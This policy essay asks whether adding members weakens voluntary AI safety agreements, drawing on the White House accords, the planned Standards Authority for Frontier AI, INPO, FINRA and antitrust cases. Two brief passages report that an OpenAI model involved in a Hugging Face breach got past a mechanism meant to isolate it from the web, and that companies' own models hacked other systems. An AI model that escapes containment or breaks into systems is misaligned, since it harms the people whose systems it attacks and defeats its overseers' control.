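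Many of the September signers were also in a different business. Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell software to other companies, and some of the promises hardly apply to a company that doesn't develop frontier models. A company's line of work can matter more than when it signed. Palantir, which works for military and intelligence agencies, was the only company to satisfy all three indicators on protecting weights.

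Promises that don't apply to a company can also raise its score. Wang and colleagues gave companies that don't generate sound or images full marks for labelling such content. Without those four labelling indicators, the July signers average 64 percent and the September signers 37 percent, and the gap between them grows from 24 points to 28.

The early signers had about two months longer than the later ones to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect that the early signers' business already fitted the promises better.

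The scores also measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. Salesforce, for example, pays outsiders who find security flaws, but it got no credit because it didn't say whether the payments covered flaws in its AI systems. A large developer with a team that writes safety reports will score better than a small one that does the same work without publishing it.

In the same data, the Forum's four founders satisfied an average of 23.5 of the 30 indicators, while Amazon and Meta, which joined later, each satisfied 20, fewer than any founder. But Meta released the weights of its main models for anyone to download, so it had little reason to guard them. Without the three indicators on weights, the gap shrinks from 3.5 indicators to about two. With only two later members, the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

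Later signers therefore performed worse, much as the later entrants to Responsible Care were dirtier than the firms that stayed out. Both findings are evidence about who joins. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their results can't show whether early signers made less effort after the others joined.

#### The Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are a second, much smaller test. In May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set the level at which risks became intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

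METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in 2025. Ten of the 16 original signers (63 percent) had published one, as had two of the four later signers, Magic and Nvidia (50 percent). If one more later signer had published a framework, the later group would have had the higher rate.

Each signer sets its own thresholds, so a careless new signer can't lower anyone else's, though rivals can still affect them indirectly. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would do so only after announcing the change and judging that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The clause is an example of the coverage effect in the ceiling model.

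### Whether any requirement has weakened

None of the five arrangements has clearly weakened a requirement after new members joined, but they have few binding requirements to weaken.

The White House commitments became broader between rounds. In July 2023 they covered only models more powerful than anything the industry had yet released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could have signed without ever having to do anything. In September the White House extended them to any model more powerful than the signer's own best. A model that beats the whole industry also beats its maker's previous best, so the new wording covers everything the old wording did and more. The change made recruitment worthwhile by giving the new signers something to comply with. It is little evidence of how recruits would vote, since signers of a pledge don't have a vote.

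Growth could also prevent a group from writing a rule in the first place, which is harder to detect. The Frontier Model Forum still has no published rule on how long members must test a model or who must check the results. In the ten months before Amazon and Meta joined, its four founders published only two briefs, one on red-teaming and one on measuring computing power. The two new members could be the reason there is still no rule, but the founders' own reluctance or worries about antitrust law would explain it just as well.

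SAFE may soon provide better evidence. The Alliance published the August draft on GitHub, where anyone can see proposed changes and who made them, and its website still presented the draft as open for comment in early September. If the final text drops the four-day deadline or the duty to report near misses, researchers should be able to see whether a founder or a recruit asked for the change. They may find it harder to tell whether the Alliance softened SAFE to recruit companies that haven't joined, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

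## The three-lab plan and the six-company accord of 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out of SAFE while they planned a body of their own. On 29 September 2026, five days after the press reported details of that plan, they also signed a much shorter accord at the White House with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The three-company plan covers subjects that the six-company accord leaves out. That doesn't establish that the larger group could only agree on less, because the two also had different authors and sponsors, and only the accord exists as a signed text.

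### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea goes back to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body. He suggested modelling it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, instead of creating a new federal agency, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The body would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

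The three companies first wanted the government to take part. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order to create one. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, which may be another account of the same events. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. By 24 September they had decided to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

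So the plan lost its government backing while the group stayed at three companies. If the reports are right, Meta and Nvidia weakened the plan without being members. Keeping reluctant firms out of a consortium doesn't stop them from lobbying a government whose help it needs.

#### What it would do

李 lists four functions for the Standards Authority:

- supporting outside tests of models before their release,
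- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents,
- spelling out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made,
- deciding which organisations and people are qualified to act as auditors.

The third would address a weakness of the 2023 White House commitments, which were so general that Wang and colleagues needed 30 indicators to score them. If the Authority wrote down what protecting a model's weights involves, for example, it would be much easier to tell whether a company was doing it.

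The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should also run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some tests, but some members of the group doubt it has the resources for increasingly complex ones and want to add to its work. If the Authority ran its own tests, it would see the results directly rather than depend on what approved auditors, probably paid by the developers, chose to report.

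#### Who would belong

Membership is also undecided. The Authority would set the criteria for "frontier" models, which would need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The standards would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, so it is unclear how the Authority could apply them to a company that refused to join.

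The Authority's founders would have a commercial interest in where they set the threshold. A low threshold could subject small competitors to expensive tests, while a high one could exempt a fast-improving rival for another year. Some people in the industry worry that the Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have little say in its standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already objected to who was writing the guardrails for AI, though he agreed that they were needed. He accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

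Gomez's complaint suggests a drawback of staying small that the ceiling model leaves out. A few committed companies may be able to agree on a strict rule, but their rivals have reason to suspect its purpose. The steel companies' defence of the electrical code shows that such suspicions can be justified even when the stricter rule may be safer.

The working group has discussed several well-known people for senior posts, including Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which evaluates AI models. Well-chosen leaders could reassure outsiders, but Barnes might have to help decide whether her own organisation qualified as an auditor. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

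#### What it could enforce

The labs have not said what powers the Authority would have over a member that broke its rules. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA works only because a government agency backs it. The Authority would have no such backing and seems unlikely to get it while Congress is deadlocked and the administration opposes slowing AI down. 李 reports a different doubt from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, who thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation, which may not solve the problem.

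The Authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. In mid-October, Austin described the three companies as still building it.

### The White House accord

According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, the accord began with a conversation at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about possible principles and circulated a draft before President Trump's lunch for technology executives on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

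Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and the president of OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

Reports give the document two titles. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) and Stan call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The six companies and four commitments match, so the reports describe the same agreement. The first title is the better choice because Stan gives it as the title of the document that Trump posted online. It also fits an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that Trump signed the same day to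 replace the term "artificial intelligence". The other title may be a heading within the text or the name of an earlier draft.

#### Four commitments on one page

The accord asks each company to do four things:

- Build "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems.
- Put a dedicated team in charge of those controls.
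- Hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work.
- Form an independent committee of its board to oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Each layer checks the one before it, which is more than Responsible Care offered in its first decade. But like the chemical codes, the accord specifies what a company must set up and leaves the results to the company. An auditor can report that a company's controls work as designed even if the company designed them to catch very little.

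The signers were already doing some of this. Deutscher notes that the leading labs have internal controls and that these sometimes fail. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach got past a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Downs and his colleagues measured a treaty by how much it changes behaviour. By that standard, the internal controls may add little. The auditor and the board committee could add more, depending on how many companies already had them.

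The accord originally had no deadlines or penalties. It states that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. It also provides for regular meetings for the companies to develop standards and best practices. These meetings make it more like a consortium than most pledges are, but it doesn't specify how the companies would make decisions there or how another company could join.

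#### How people received it

The accord's defenders mostly praised its flexibility. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including on safety. Huang said the developers were "moving together as one." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

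Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing when the companies had just disclosed hacking by their own models. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

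Even one signer, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, was lukewarm. He said after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion." Anthropic would probably have accepted a stricter text, since it was also planning the Standards Authority.

### The December deadlines

A few days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In early December, the task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from a White House statement.

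| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee that will check compliance |

The signatories were the same as in September, although the statement names SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The standard therefore became stricter while membership and coverage stayed the same. Anyone who checks a standard only when a new member joins would miss this change.

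One possible cause is pressure from lawmakers. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Congress was preparing for new debates on AI safety under Democratic control from January, and that two senators had written to the task force in November to ask for stronger security standards. The companies may have wanted progress they could cite before those debates began. The meeting may instead have settled details that nobody had time to discuss in September.

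#### What the deadlines leave open

A company could meet every deadline without becoming much safer. The minimum standards are internal, so each company writes its own. One might require tests of every model that can write software, while another might test only its most powerful model, and both would have met the January deadline. The roadmap due in December is a plan for controls that may come much later. The companies have promised only to aim for a board committee meeting.

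The accord has even less detail about the auditors. A company must hire one by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The published terms also don't specify who counts as independent, how much access an auditor gets, or whether anyone outside the company will see the findings. ISO 14001 certification, by contrast, requires annual audits against a common standard.

The Standards Authority could fill part of this gap, since one of its functions would be to decide who is qualified to audit a lab. But it may not exist until 2027, after all six companies are due to have chosen their auditors. It might then have to rule that auditors chosen by its own founders are unqualified.

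It is also unclear how firm the dates are. LaCasse calls them binding, while Stan says the pledges remain voluntary. The difference matters little at present because nobody has announced what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two more agreements followed within about ten weeks of the accord. On 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France and Canada, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

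The Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on UK-US relations, drafted them over about two months. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed in early December. The companies promise in ten principles to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design", to keep it under human control and to protect the environment. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

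| | Signatories | Duties | Deadlines | Outside checks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | None yet; three companies are planning it | Planned standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Planned tests before release, by qualified outsiders | Undecided |
| White House accord | 6 companies and President Trump | Internal controls, safety team, auditor, board review | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | External auditor chosen by the company | None announced |
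| Paris Call | 10 companies and 6 countries | Outside testing, shared incident alerts | None | Testing "where appropriate" | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles | At least 5 companies | Ten general principles | None reported | None reported | Unclear |

Agreements with more companies aren't consistently weaker. The Paris Call has the most companies, but it covers incident alerts, which the accord omits. The accord does, however, call for an auditor without the qualifier "where appropriate". The Dumfries House Principles seem the least specific of the three signed texts, although LaCasse names only five companies among their signatories.

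Anthropic and OpenAI take part in all four, so the strictest terms those two would accept can't explain why the texts differ. Microsoft stayed out of the Washington accord but later signed the two European agreements, which suggests it has no general objection to voluntary safety pledges. Its reasons for not signing the accord remain unknown.

### Did the larger group weaken the accord?

The best evidence that adding members weakened the standards comes from Meta and Nvidia. Their leaders had reportedly helped to stall the federal version of the three-lab plan. When the two companies then joined the three labs in an agreement, it omitted outside testing before release and incident reporting, both of which the labs wanted the Authority to cover. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to." An agreement written so that every company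 can sign it will tend to be no stricter than the least willing company will accept.

That argument would be stronger if the accord had stayed the same. Suppose that, on the ceiling model's scale, the three labs would each accept at most 0.6 and the most reluctant of the six companies would accept at most 0.3. If the six had negotiated the strictest text they would all sign, the September accord would have stood at 0.3, and they could not have made it stricter until the reluctant company changed its mind. But if Zuckerberg's draft stood at 0.2 and nobody pressed for more, the same six could move to 0.3 in December without any change in their ceilings.

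The December dates fit the second account slightly better, because the companies added them quickly and without any reported fight. They don't rule out the first, since the new Congress could have made the reluctant company willing to accept more. They also don't show that the six would agree to testing before release, which may be the real disagreement.

#### The drafter and the sponsor

A Meta draft might have been just as undemanding if Zuckerberg had sent it only to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development, so the text may reflect what his own company wanted. Or he may have left out tougher clauses because he expected other companies to refuse them, in which case the size of the group weakened the text before anyone had seen it. The draft circulated before the lunch, along with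 any replies, could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if one of the three labs asked for more and another company refused.

The government also had limits on what it would accept. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth and ruled out support for "guardrails" or other restrictions. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few weeks earlier, according to Austin, Trump had threatened the labs with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down. Trump may therefore have been less willing to accept restrictions than any of the six companies, and might have withheld his signature over a clause that could delay a release even if they had all accepted it.

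However, the government's involvement may also have made cooperation easier. The labs had called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety, and Austin thinks official approval for their regular meetings "looks a lot like a soft antitrust waiver." She also sees a threat in the government's role. The morning after the signing, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission revealed that his agency had been investigating several of the signatories for weeks, and Trump soon appointed him to the task force. The administration could therefore tolerate joint standards it liked while pursuing companies that agreed to slow down together. Informal approval also wouldn't necessarily protect the companies from a lawsuit by a rival, like the one Carlon brought over the electrical code.

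The same government later helped set the December deadlines, so its sponsorship has worked both for and against stricter standards. It seems to have favoured checks on companies' internal procedures while resisting anything that might slow a release.

#### Haste, and a plan that binds nobody

The accord went from Zuckerberg's idea to a signed text in about a week, and that speed alone may explain why it was one page long and had no dates. Six companies would need longer than that to agree on which tests a model must pass, even if they all wanted strict ones. But more time doesn't always produce more detail, since the Dumfries House Principles took about two months, with what the King called "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", and are more general than the accord.

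The most serious problem with the comparison is that the Standards Authority is still a plan. It has published no standards, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people involved in the discussions. Groups often drop ambitious provisions when they have to write them down and sign them, and this plan has already lost its federal oversight. The three labs might still settle for a text as vague as the accord, even without other members.

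As of early December, the six-company accord requires more of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic than their own plan does. They have promised under the accord to hire auditors by the end of the month, while the Authority has not yet required anything of them. The accord may well omit testing before release partly because its membership is larger, but the evidence for this is mostly the known views of Meta and Nvidia. The three labs could provide better evidence by publishing the Authority's first standards before they decide whether to admit the other signatories.

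## Rules that let a consortium grow without lowering its requirements

Adopting a standard before admitting new members protects it only if those members can't easily repeal or ignore it later. Other industries have tried several rules to prevent this, and all have drawbacks.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

An entry test requires applicants to show what they already do on safety before they get a vote or a label. It counters adverse selection, since a careless firm would have to improve first, and it tends to keep out firms whose acceptance ceilings are far below the existing rule. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria are one such test. But a company that passes could dismiss half its safety staff a year later, so a consortium would have to repeat the test regularly. A strict test also turns away firms that, like the dirtiest factories in the ISO 14001 studies, have a lot of room to improve.

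A consortium can admit reluctant firms and still let stricter members commit to more by setting a minimum standard for everyone and optional higher levels. Suppose stringency is scored from 0 to 1, and the strictest rules six firms would accept score 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. If all six must accept the same rule, it can't exceed 0.3, and the firms' scores add up to 1.8. If the consortium adds an optional level at 0.6, the three strictest firms can join it, which raises the total to 2.7.

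Offering levels above the minimum requirement helps much less when the main danger is a catastrophe at the least careful firm, because that firm will meet only the minimum. Customers also have to notice the levels. Otherwise a firm at 0.6 pays for extra testing and gets the same credit as a firm at 0.3.

Members can have different rights as well as different duties. The American nuclear operators' safety institute has full members, which run the plants, and associate members, which are joint owners. Suppliers and foreign utilities also take part in its programmes, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. An AI consortium could let a new developer share incident reports for two years before it gets a vote. The wait would make it harder for a company to do what Allied did over the electrical code and recruit voters for a single decision. But some developers might refuse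 to join a group whose rules they couldn't influence.

### Making a rule hard to repeal

A consortium can let a simple majority tighten a requirement but only a supermajority loosen it, which limits newcomers' voting power. The table shows how large a consortium with three founders must grow before newcomers can repeal a rule without any founder's vote.

| Votes needed to lower a rule | Members at which newcomers can do it alone |
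|---|---|
| More than half | 7 |
| Two thirds | 9 |
| Three quarters | 12 |
| Nine tenths | 30 |

Class voting would protect the rule at any size, if the founders or a group of independent experts had to agree separately.

The Paris climate agreement has a looser version of this rule. Countries promise that each new climate plan will go further than the last, but nobody can enforce the promise, and a country can leave, as the United States has done twice.

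A lock on repeal may also make firms accept weaker rules. A company might agree to 30 days of testing for a one-year trial, but to only 20 if it expected the rule to be permanent. Somebody also has to decide what counts as lowering a requirement. Replacing 30 days of testing by a company's own staff with 20 days by outsiders could plausibly count as either a cut or an improvement. Members who can't repeal a rule may instead try to define its terms narrowly, which a lock on the text wouldn't prevent.

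### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. The best-known history of its early years is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Taylor and Wolak (2012) draw on that book in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, where they ask whether banks could set up a similar organization.

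INPO sends each plant teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. They assess the condition of the equipment, the plant's procedures and management, and how well employees know their jobs. By 2010 INPO had carried out more than 1,200 of these reviews, an average of over 16 per plant. In ANS's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's strategy chief explains that it also monitors operating data between visits and writes up an "area for improvement" if it finds a large enough gap.

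INPO staff present the results to the utility's chief executive in front of the plant's managers. Once a year all the chief executives meet in private, and INPO shows them every utility's grade by name, from one (best) to five (worst). One chief executive, who called this "management by embarrassment," told Rees that those with a grade of one "get a big smile on their face", while those with fours and fives sit through a frank discussion of their problems.

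At first INPO also sent its full reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording tactful and restrained, because chief executives were nervous about how the reports might affect them. INPO then started sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, says this made discussions more open.

#### What INPO does when a utility resists

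Only the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can order a plant to close, but INPO has several times pressed owners to shut a plant down, delay a restart or replace managers.

The best-known case is Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in the 1980s. INPO found the managers weren't enforcing standards and head office wasn't supporting changes. A year later it found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote the chief executive a stern letter and met him privately, but the next evaluation was still poor. INPO then set up an industry panel, which harshly criticised the company's senior management. The board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

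Taylor and Wolak treat this as proof that INPO could hold a utility accountable. However, the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty. The company was already losing money on the idle plant when its managers left, so peer pressure alone probably wasn't enough.

Insurance adds to the pressure. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, thinks an American plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners help pay for a very large accident at any one plant.

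The NRC relies on INPO too. A former NRC official told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. The NRC's chair called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

#### Did it work?

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time a year after the Three Mile Island accident. By 2010 they were producing almost 91 percent of their maximum output. Output isn't the same as safety, but the risk of an unplanned outage also fell after the accident, and it fell most at the plants where it had been highest, as one would hope from a body that puts pressure on laggards.

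It is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Taylor and Wolak also credit changes at the NRC, shared engineering research, state pricing schemes that rewarded output, and mergers that put more plants under experienced operators. By 2012, ten utilities owned more than 70 percent of the industry's capacity. Every utility belonged to INPO, so researchers have no American non-members for comparison. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model can't fully replace that comparison.

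INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

### Why universal membership didn't weaken INPO

Utilities help develop INPO's standards, but "INPO decides", according to slides published by CSIS, a think tank. A reluctant utility therefore can't block a standard as it could if members had to agree on each requirement. The NRC's regulations set a legal minimum, and INPO's grades reward performance above it, much like the common floor with higher levels.

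The utilities control INPO's board, which consists of industry executives. The founders first wanted outside directors, but others argued that the industry wouldn't accept outsiders' authority. The chief executives could therefore have weakened INPO, but they had several reasons not to, only some of which apply to AI companies.

The first is that an accident at any nuclear plant could have closed them all. Taylor and Wolak point out that electricity has other sources, so a frightened public could give up nuclear power, as Germany later did. Banks lacked this incentive because governments regard finance as essential. AI is probably closer to finance. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other developers worried about new laws, but their customers didn't stop using AI. A company may even gain business from a rival's accident.

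Utilities also had little to gain from cutting corners, since most served separate areas at regulated prices. Taylor and Wolak worry that this has changed where plants sell power on open markets. A 1,000-megawatt reactor with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour earns about $40,000 an hour above those costs when the price is $55, and almost $3 million an hour when it reaches $3,000. An owner who suspects a valve is faulty has a strong reason to keep the reactor running until the price drops. AI developers face a similar temptation whenever a rival is about to release a better model.

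Reactors are also easy to compare. INPO can count automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, but AI companies have no agreed measure of how safely they develop models. No American regulator can shut down an AI lab the way the NRC can shut down a reactor, and a lab doesn't need a consortium's approval to get insurance.

INPO's record is also weak evidence about growth, because nearly every operator belonged from the start. Only now is INPO facing a large group of newcomers. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was "too early" to commit. INPO has invited new companies onto an advisory committee where they can influence how it operates. If its standards for small reactors turn out to be easier, it will take some care to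 tell whether the new companies weakened them or small reactors don't need such strict standards. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture.

### Outside certification and published results

Outside certification helps guard against members who join without doing the work and founders who stop doing it. The chemical industry added it to its Responsible Care programme in 2002. King recalls in an article for the Tuck School of Business that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings about its members. But it also changed the programme's leadership and set up a system for helping and disciplining members that fell short.

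King thinks the changes worked. He cites a 2005 study he wrote with Lenox and Terlaak, which found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste. This is encouraging, but the study came out only three years after certification began, and its main subject was ISO 14001. None of the larger studies of members' pollution covers years after 2001. There is good evidence that the old Responsible Care failed, but much less evidence that certification fixed it.

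Auditors also have a reason to be lenient, since the company they check usually pays them and can choose a different one next time.

Publishing results lets outsiders reward or punish individual members, so a group doesn't have to punish them itself. Since 1971, a body set up by American advertisers has investigated complaints about misleading advertisements and published its decisions. By 1998 it had handled more than 3,500 cases, and the advertiser dropped or changed the advertisement in a clear majority of them, according to Pitofsky. When an advertiser refuses, the body often refers the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take legal action.

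INPO's experience seems to favor confidentiality, since its reports became more candid when fewer people read them. A reactor inspection depends on staff admitting to problems that nobody else has seen, whereas an advertisement is already public, so a published ruling reveals little that a company could have hidden. An AI consortium could use both approaches by publishing whether each member had passed its outside tests and keeping reports of near misses confidential.

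### Expulsion, and how FINRA differs from a club

The threat of suspension or expulsion works only if membership is worth more to a company than compliance costs. Otherwise, the company will leave. Expulsion also removes a careless developer from the group's inspections and incident reports, which may make everyone less safe. A suspension that ends when the company complies does less damage, and it worked for the chemical distributors that had missed their deadline.

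FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, can make a far stronger threat, because firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it by law, so expulsion puts them out of business. Its predecessor began in 1939 as a voluntary body, although the law let its members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other. For a time, brokers could choose direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead, but Congress ended that option in 1983.

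FINRA can't change most of its rules alone. It submits a proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

These powers largely prevent growth from weakening the rules. A brokerage that dislikes a strict rule can't credibly threaten to leave, and new members couldn't vote to repeal it without the SEC's consent, however many joined. Brokerages can still lobby the SEC, or move into financial advice, which FINRA doesn't regulate. Legal backing also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades, and neither FINRA nor the SEC detected his fraud.

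Without these powers, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have to rely on the value of membership, like any other club.

### What competition law allows

Rivals can break competition law by jointly excluding another company, even over a safety standard. The leading case is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society writes safety codes for boilers, including rules on devices that cut off the fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices but had just lost an important customer to Hydrolevel, whose device cut off the fuel after a short delay. One of McDonnell & Miller's executives sat on the society's boiler subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society whether such a delay was acceptable, and the chairman then drafted the society's reply.

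The reply suggested that the device might not be safe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, even though it hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it. An AI consortium could face the same problem if a member's employee helped decide whether a rival's model met the consortium's standard. It would need to keep members with a stake in the outcome out of such decisions, as well as votes on the standard's text.

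Antitrust law allows many ordinary rules. Pitofsky saw virtually no risk when an association announces guidelines that members don't promise to follow. Companies that sue after failing to win certification nearly always lose, especially if they can still sell without it. Courts don't automatically treat an expulsion as illegal unless the group has market power or controls something a firm needs to compete.

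Valentine says American courts ask whether such a group's members have the same economic interests, whether its standards are mandatory, and whether its members together have market power. If the three leading AI labs formed a consortium with binding rules, it would do badly on all three questions. Growing by admitting customers and independent experts could reduce the legal risk, because the members' economic interests would be more varied.

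#### Agreeing to slow down

A joint promise to delay or withhold products is harder to defend than a testing rule, because it limits what customers can buy. Pitofsky describes a case in which American broadcasters agreed not to let companies advertise more than one product in a 30-second commercial. The court found the agreement illegal because it raised demand for advertising time, and therefore its price. In another case, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding should be banned because it would lead to unsafe buildings.

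Lawyers disagree about how far the second case reaches. One expert on a panel assembled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought it might bar regulators from ever weighing safety against harm to competition. Pitofsky thought that refusing absolutely to consider safety would go too far. He cited a legal scholar who suggested that the Court might have written a different opinion if it had believed the buildings would fall down.

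How a consortium writes a rule may matter a great deal. A rule that requires each company to pass a test, then lets it choose its own release date, resembles an ordinary product standard. But an agreement that nobody will release a model before March looks much more like a cartel, even if the companies are all sincerely worried about safety.

AI companies already face a claim of this kind. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

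#### Where regulators stand

Companies have had no official guidance on collaborating with competitors since the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and the Justice Department said that collaborations that help competition were "not only permissible but also encouraged." The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

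Legal uncertainty affects even modest cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Frontier Model Forum to share signs that outsiders were copying their models, they weren't sure what they could lawfully tell each other.

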